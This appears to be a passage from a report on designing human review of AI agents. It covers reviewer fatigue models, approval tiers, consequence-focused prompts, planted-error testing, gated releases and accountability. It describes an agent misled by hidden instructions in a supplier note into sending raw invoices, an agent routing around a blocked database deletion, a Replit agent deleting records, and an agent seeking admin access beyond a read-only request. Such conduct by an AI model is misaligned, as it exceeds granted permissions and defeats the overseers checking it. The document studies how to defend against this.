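The EU rules on changing systems cannot have a track record until they apply. The FDA has more experience. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with an early version of such a plan. It has since authorised other devices with plans.

The FDA's authorisation of a company's update plan doesn't show that the later updates helped patients. To judge the plans, outsiders would need to know how many updates each company tested, how many failed, and how the released versions performed in hospitals. The FDA doesn't routinely publish these figures. There also seems to be no study comparing devices updated under a plan with devices whose makers apply again for each significant change, so the main arguments for the plans are their design and the time they save.

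## Designing review and update checks that work

Even where the law requires a human reviewer, the organisation has to decide which actions the reviewer sees, what information accompanies them, and how changes to the system are released. There is more evidence that review often fails than that specific designs work. Much of the evidence for specific designs comes from simulations, small experiments and companies that sell the tools they recommend.

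### How many actions to escalate

Escalation means sending an action to a person instead of letting it run automatically. Escalating more actions lets reviewers stop ones they would otherwise never see, but each request uses up some of the attention they need for later ones. Turan (2026) models this trade-off for coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. For the action at position *n* in the reviewer's queue, the chance is

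*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Suppose the capacity is 25 and an agent proposes 100 actions, 5 of them dangerous. The company could escalate everything, or use a filter that escalates 30 actions and happens to include 4 of the dangerous ones:

| Actions escalated | Positions of the dangerous ones | Chance of catching each | Caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 100%, 90%, 50%, 20%, 20% | 2.8 of 5 |
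| 30 | 5, 12, 20, 28 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 94% | 3.94 of 5 |

With the filter, one dangerous action runs without review, but the reviewer still stops more of them in total. In this example, the shorter queue is safer only if the filter finds at least about three of the five dangerous actions. If it picked 30 actions at random, it would include 1.5 dangerous ones on average, and the company would do better to escalate everything.

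Turan ran the model on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand. A language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

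Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and he says the result follows from that assumption. The model shows that more review can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but not that a company should escalate 64% of its agents' actions. Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, so a perfect filter would have escalated about two-thirds of the actions. The best rate is probably far lower where one action in a thousand is dangerous.

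The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers. Real reviewers take breaks, and Anthropic's 1,053 testers missed most planted commands even early in a session. A reviewer who was half as reliable at every position would catch half as many dangerous actions at every escalation rate, so the best rate would stay the same. The speed of the decline matters more than where the reviewer starts, and measuring it would take a study of real reviewers, which Turan proposes as the next step.

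### Sorting actions by risk

Approval tiers reserve people's attention for actions that could do serious or lasting harm. AWS suggests letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter conditions for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Those conditions might include several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

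Whether someone can undo an action matters as much as how likely it is to go wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all mistakes. If an edit to a draft has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a £5 repair, reviewing it saves 2.5p on average. If an email to every customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a mistake that costs £50,000, reviewing it saves £25 on average.

Anthropic also designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and no approval prompt can override this. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

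AWS and Anthropic disagree about how to sort the actions. AWS wants the final decision to be based on fixed rules, because hidden instructions that mislead the agent could also mislead a language model that reads the same web pages and files. Anthropic uses a language model but doesn't give it the agent's explanations.

Fixed rules are predictable, but an agent may find a way round them. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports on an interview in which Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, describes an agent that has to upgrade a database and decides to delete and recreate it. If it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to reach the same goal. Blocking the delete command is therefore not enough, and the company has to remove every means of destroying the database. Brandwine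 says that agents do much better when the prompt explains why an action is forbidden, but he gives no figures.

People will also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Real employees might agree more or less than that, but a company can't expect the boundaries between tiers to be obvious, so it has to set them as policy.

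AWS lets a reviewer approve a pattern once so that matching actions skip review later. It says each approval should cover a specific command or resource, and managers should be able to inspect and withdraw it. With an approval that narrow, somebody has at least thought about the action in advance. Many Claude Code users had instead written rules that approved almost any command.

A company must also decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. AWS's usual fallback is to block the action. This is safe, but frequent blocks give staff a reason to press for fewer approvals. AWS gives no data on whether tiers raise the catch rate, so the argument for them is based mostly on what is known about fatigue.

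### Showing reviewers the consequences

An attentive reviewer can approve every step of a task and still miss harm that comes from how the steps fit together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The reviewer sees no reason to refuse because the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary.

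The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
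| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version included a sentence above the buttons stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices and would now send it to the auditor. This was not labeled a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the agent's actions with the user's instructions.

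Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, reviewers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence view than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The consequence view also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

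Better information takes longer to read. At these speeds, 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence view. A company that wants informed review therefore has to escalate fewer actions. The volunteers also knew they were judging requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand might soon stop reading the sentence above the buttons.

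The summary sentence also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software that traces where files come from detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and flagged the other six as lacking enough evidence. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent, but they did not test how reviewers would respond to one. They suggest sending people the cases where the software flags a gap in its evidence. This seems sensible because the software can then block clear violations by itself. When it did so, successful attacks against one agent fell from 52 of 120 to 6.

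Plans also show people more than a single command. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but a plan describes only what the agent intends to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Approving a plan protects the user only if a person or a program then checks the agent's actions against it. Anthropic reports a case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control, and Anthropic's classifier detected the mismatch.

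*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) makes the same argument more generally, that people authorise tasks, permission systems control single operations, and the harm shows up in outcomes. One of Huang's examples is a Replit coding agent that deleted the records of 1,206 executives from an investor's database. It may not be the best illustration, since a prompt that clearly described the deletion might have prevented it.

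### Testing reviewers with planted errors

None of these designs shows whether an organisation's own reviewers catch mistakes. The organisation can test this by planting known errors among the real requests, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to act on the results, for example by giving a reviewer who misses planted errors a break, a different task or more training.

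A few planted errors are not enough to estimate one reviewer's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 9 out of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 56% to almost 100%. With 90 out of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. A team can reach a sample that size sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, but the average may hide one reviewer who approves everything.

The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Reviewers might catch every command that deletes a whole disk but miss a refund that the customer never requested. Past incidents are a good source of examples. The organisation should also count how often reviewers refuse harmless requests.

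Reviewers who know they are being tested with planted errors will probably pay more attention. That is useful if the organisation keeps planting errors, but a single announced test would overstate how well people review the rest of the time. Experiments with planted errors, on coding agents and on mammograms, have exposed failures that would not show up in approval rates, but they haven't shown that regular testing makes reviewers better.

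Mitchell and colleagues also propose signals that are easier to collect. Attention may be fading if a reviewer spends no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones, disagrees with the agent less over time, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since people also get faster as they learn a job. The researchers acknowledge that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the scores in performance reviews, people may learn to spot the planted items instead of the real mistakes.

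### Releasing an update through a gate

A reviewer who handles single actions well can still miss a change to the rules behind them. A gated release puts a checkpoint before the change takes effect. Take the refund agent that wants to note that regular customers need no receipt. A gated release might go as follows:

1. **Propose.** The agent saves the note as a candidate. The version that serves customers carries on without it.
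2. **Version.** The system records what changed, when and why. It stores the candidate together with the matching prompts, tools and model, so that staff can later restore the complete set.
3. **Test offline.** The candidate works through past cases, including some where a refund was wrong. The tests should cover safety as well as performance, and use cases that played no part in producing the change.
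4. **Approve.** If the candidate passes, the people responsible for that level of risk decide whether to accept it.
5. **Release in stages.** A small share of customers gets the new version first.
6. **Monitor.** Staff compare refunds and complaints under the old and new versions.
7. **Roll back.** If the results get worse, the system restores the earlier version.

For the fourth step, AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sets out three tiers:

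| Risk | Examples of changes | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automated tests |
| Medium | New tool connections, restructured prompts, model settings | Automated tests and a colleague's review |
| High | More autonomy, new kinds of tool, a new model, changes to guardrails | Automated tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

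The tests run first, so nobody spends time on a change that fails them. Choosing the tier is the difficult part. Raising the refund agent's approval threshold from £100 to £500 would clearly be high-risk. The note about receipts also affects who gets money, though it looks like a minor change of wording. At xAI, a few lines of text made Grok a public embarrassment. AWS limits the lowest tier to edits that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour, but a company may not know whether an edit qualifies until it has run the tests. An agent that chooses the tier for its own changes could avoid human review altogether, so someone else has to choose it.

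AWS also suggests approving low-risk changes automatically when the approver doesn't respond in time. Changes in its lowest tier need no approver, so this would affect only changes that someone was supposed to review. If applied to the middle tier, it would let a change through without a colleague's review if the colleague didn't respond in time.

A staged release has to last long enough to reveal rare problems. Suppose an update causes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the company has 100,000 conversations a day. If 1% of conversations use the new version, there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. A full release would cause about 100 mistakes a day. Somebody also has to recognise the mistake. The small group of users who first tried OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it, so their feedback did not reveal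 the problem.

AWS recommends automatic rollback when quality falls below a set level, and quarterly tests to confirm that rollback works. Automatic rollback depends on measuring the right thing. Pythia could also roll back automatically, but it still produced prompts that found no patients with brain fog. Restoring an old version also doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid.

AWS would bar agents from modifying themselves while serving users. This suits a company's refund agent, but a personal assistant that couldn't remember a phone number until the next release would be almost useless. One compromise is to let new facts take effect at once and hold back notes that change how the agent acts. The boundary is not always clear, because a note such as "this customer always gets a refund" is worded as a fact but works as a rule.

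### Salesforce's improvement loop

Salesforce, a business software company, already uses many of these steps. It has a program that writes "skills", folders of instructions that AI agents read when they need them. Employees review each new skill before it goes into the shared collection, and the program improves itself by learning from their comments. Sechdeva, in *Closing the Loop*, describes what happens each week:

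1. The loop starts only if employees have accepted at least 15 new skills and no earlier improvement is still waiting for review.
2. A language model groups similar comments and ranks them by how often they occur and how serious they are.
3. An editing agent changes the program's instructions. It can make at most five improvements and change at most 100 lines.
4. The new version goes through three kinds of test. They check whether its skills activate when they should, whether the files follow the required format, and whether other language models judge the content to be good. If any result gets worse, the loop stops.
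5. If the new version passes, the loop submits it as a draft for a person to review.

Waiting for the previous improvement to clear review is a simple protection against saturation, because the program can't produce changes faster than people review them. The 100-line limit keeps each draft short enough to read, but it limits the size of a change more than its effect. One bad line can do a lot of damage, and a series of small edits can add up to a large change.

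In the first six cycles the loop made changes only twice, and it stopped three times because there were too few new comments. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the program had learned what reviewers wanted. That may be right, but busy or tired reviewers also write fewer comments, as happened at the software company that doubled its output. A test with planted faults would show whether reviewers still noticed problems.

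Before the seventh cycle, Salesforce changed its format rules. The loop found ten recurring complaints in 34 pull requests and corrected five of them. The system identified the outdated advice from reviewers, who had flagged it in five pull requests, although Sechdeva writes that only the system noticed it.

Salesforce wants to make the human reviewer optional. Some low-risk files are already accepted without one, after automated tests and comments from a reviewing bot. Skills still need a human reviewer because people keep correcting the bot's mistakes. If Salesforce removes that reviewer once the bot seems reliable enough, it will also lose the comments that taught the program about the new rules. It could keep some of those comments by having people review a random sample.

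### Whether to automate routine approvals

Anthropic and Brandwine both conclude that approval fatigue is a reason to let software handle routine approvals. Brandwine says that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Amazon instead relies on layers of permissions: fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, this doesn't mean removing all human oversight.

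AWS is also turning the approach into a product. Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* reports that AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical reasoning to check that agents keep to their rules, in December 2026. Such a check could be very reliable, but it covers only written rules. For example, an agent can pass every check while paying unrequested refunds if no rule forbids them.

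Mitchell and colleagues worry that deskilling will leave people unable to make the few decisions that still need a person. They want developers and employers to design for the reviewer's attention and skill as seriously as they design for the agent's abilities.

Some of the proposals slow the decision down. A reviewer might record an opinion before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Others change the reviewer's working week by adding enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. The proposals would also remove output targets and keep the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval, so developers could not be the only safety check on their own coding agents.

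Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from research on other kinds of automation and do not test them on people who supervise agents. Some may work less well than hoped. For instance, radiologists who gave their own reading first still adopted the software's wrong recommendation about a third of the time. The proposals also take time, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

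They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but say a tired reviewer may not read them or may trust them too readily. A third is that better-trained models will need no oversight, and here they repeat their warning about training on the approvals of tired reviewers. The reply about adaptation is the least certain, because nobody has spent several years studying people who supervise agents.

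Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include automated checks and limits on what needs approval, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The two sides differ mainly over whether someone who sees only a few requests will review them well. Turan's model implies that this person will do better because they are fresh, while Bainbridge's argument implies that they may do worse because they are out of practice. The answer probably depends on what other work they do. An engineer who still builds databases is better placed to judge a risky database command than someone whose whole job is to wait for alerts. A company could test this by planting errors among the few requests that still reach people, and comparing reviewers who regularly practise without AI with those who don't.

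After a series of outages, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026). Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports. The approval rule doesn't contradict Brandwine, since code changes come up less often than single commands and give an expert more to judge. But Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025. If the number of AI-assisted changes grows while the number of senior engineers falls, their approvals may become nominal too.

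### Who is accountable

Brandwine says the person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. Each of Amazon's agents has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on Eric's behalf rather than that Eric acted. This makes it easier to find out what happened. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

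But naming someone in a log doesn't give them control. IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", and the person who deploys an agent could be blamed in the same way. An employee may not have chosen the model, written the permission rules or been able to inspect the classifier. If the classifier lets a harmful command through, Sterz and colleagues' conditions suggest that the employee is to blame only for what they could have known and prevented. The rest of the blame belongs to the managers who chose the tool and the company that built it. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic explains how it would divide the blame in such a case.

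Mitchell and colleagues say more about who should share the work of oversight than about who should be held responsible for a failure. If an employer ignores their advice on breaks and workload, and a tired reviewer approves something disastrous, only the reviewer's name will appear in the log.

### Who checks the checker

Software that approves an agent's actions can fail too, and its failures may be harder to notice than the agent's. In the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so their staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. They make this a research priority, which suggests that there is no settled method yet.

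Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agents' software and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work. Planted errors suit this outside testing well because customers can give the same set to the software and the human reviewers and see whether both miss the same ones. If they do, adding a human reviewer achieves little.

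The people who build the checker must not see the test set in advance. Apollo Research followed this rule when it retested Anthropic's classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. After the changes, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The update was clearly worth making, but because it also introduced new failures, the checker needs its own gated release. AWS puts guardrail changes in its highest risk tier. Claude Code's users have no part in approving changes to the classifier, so they depend on Anthropic to run that process well.
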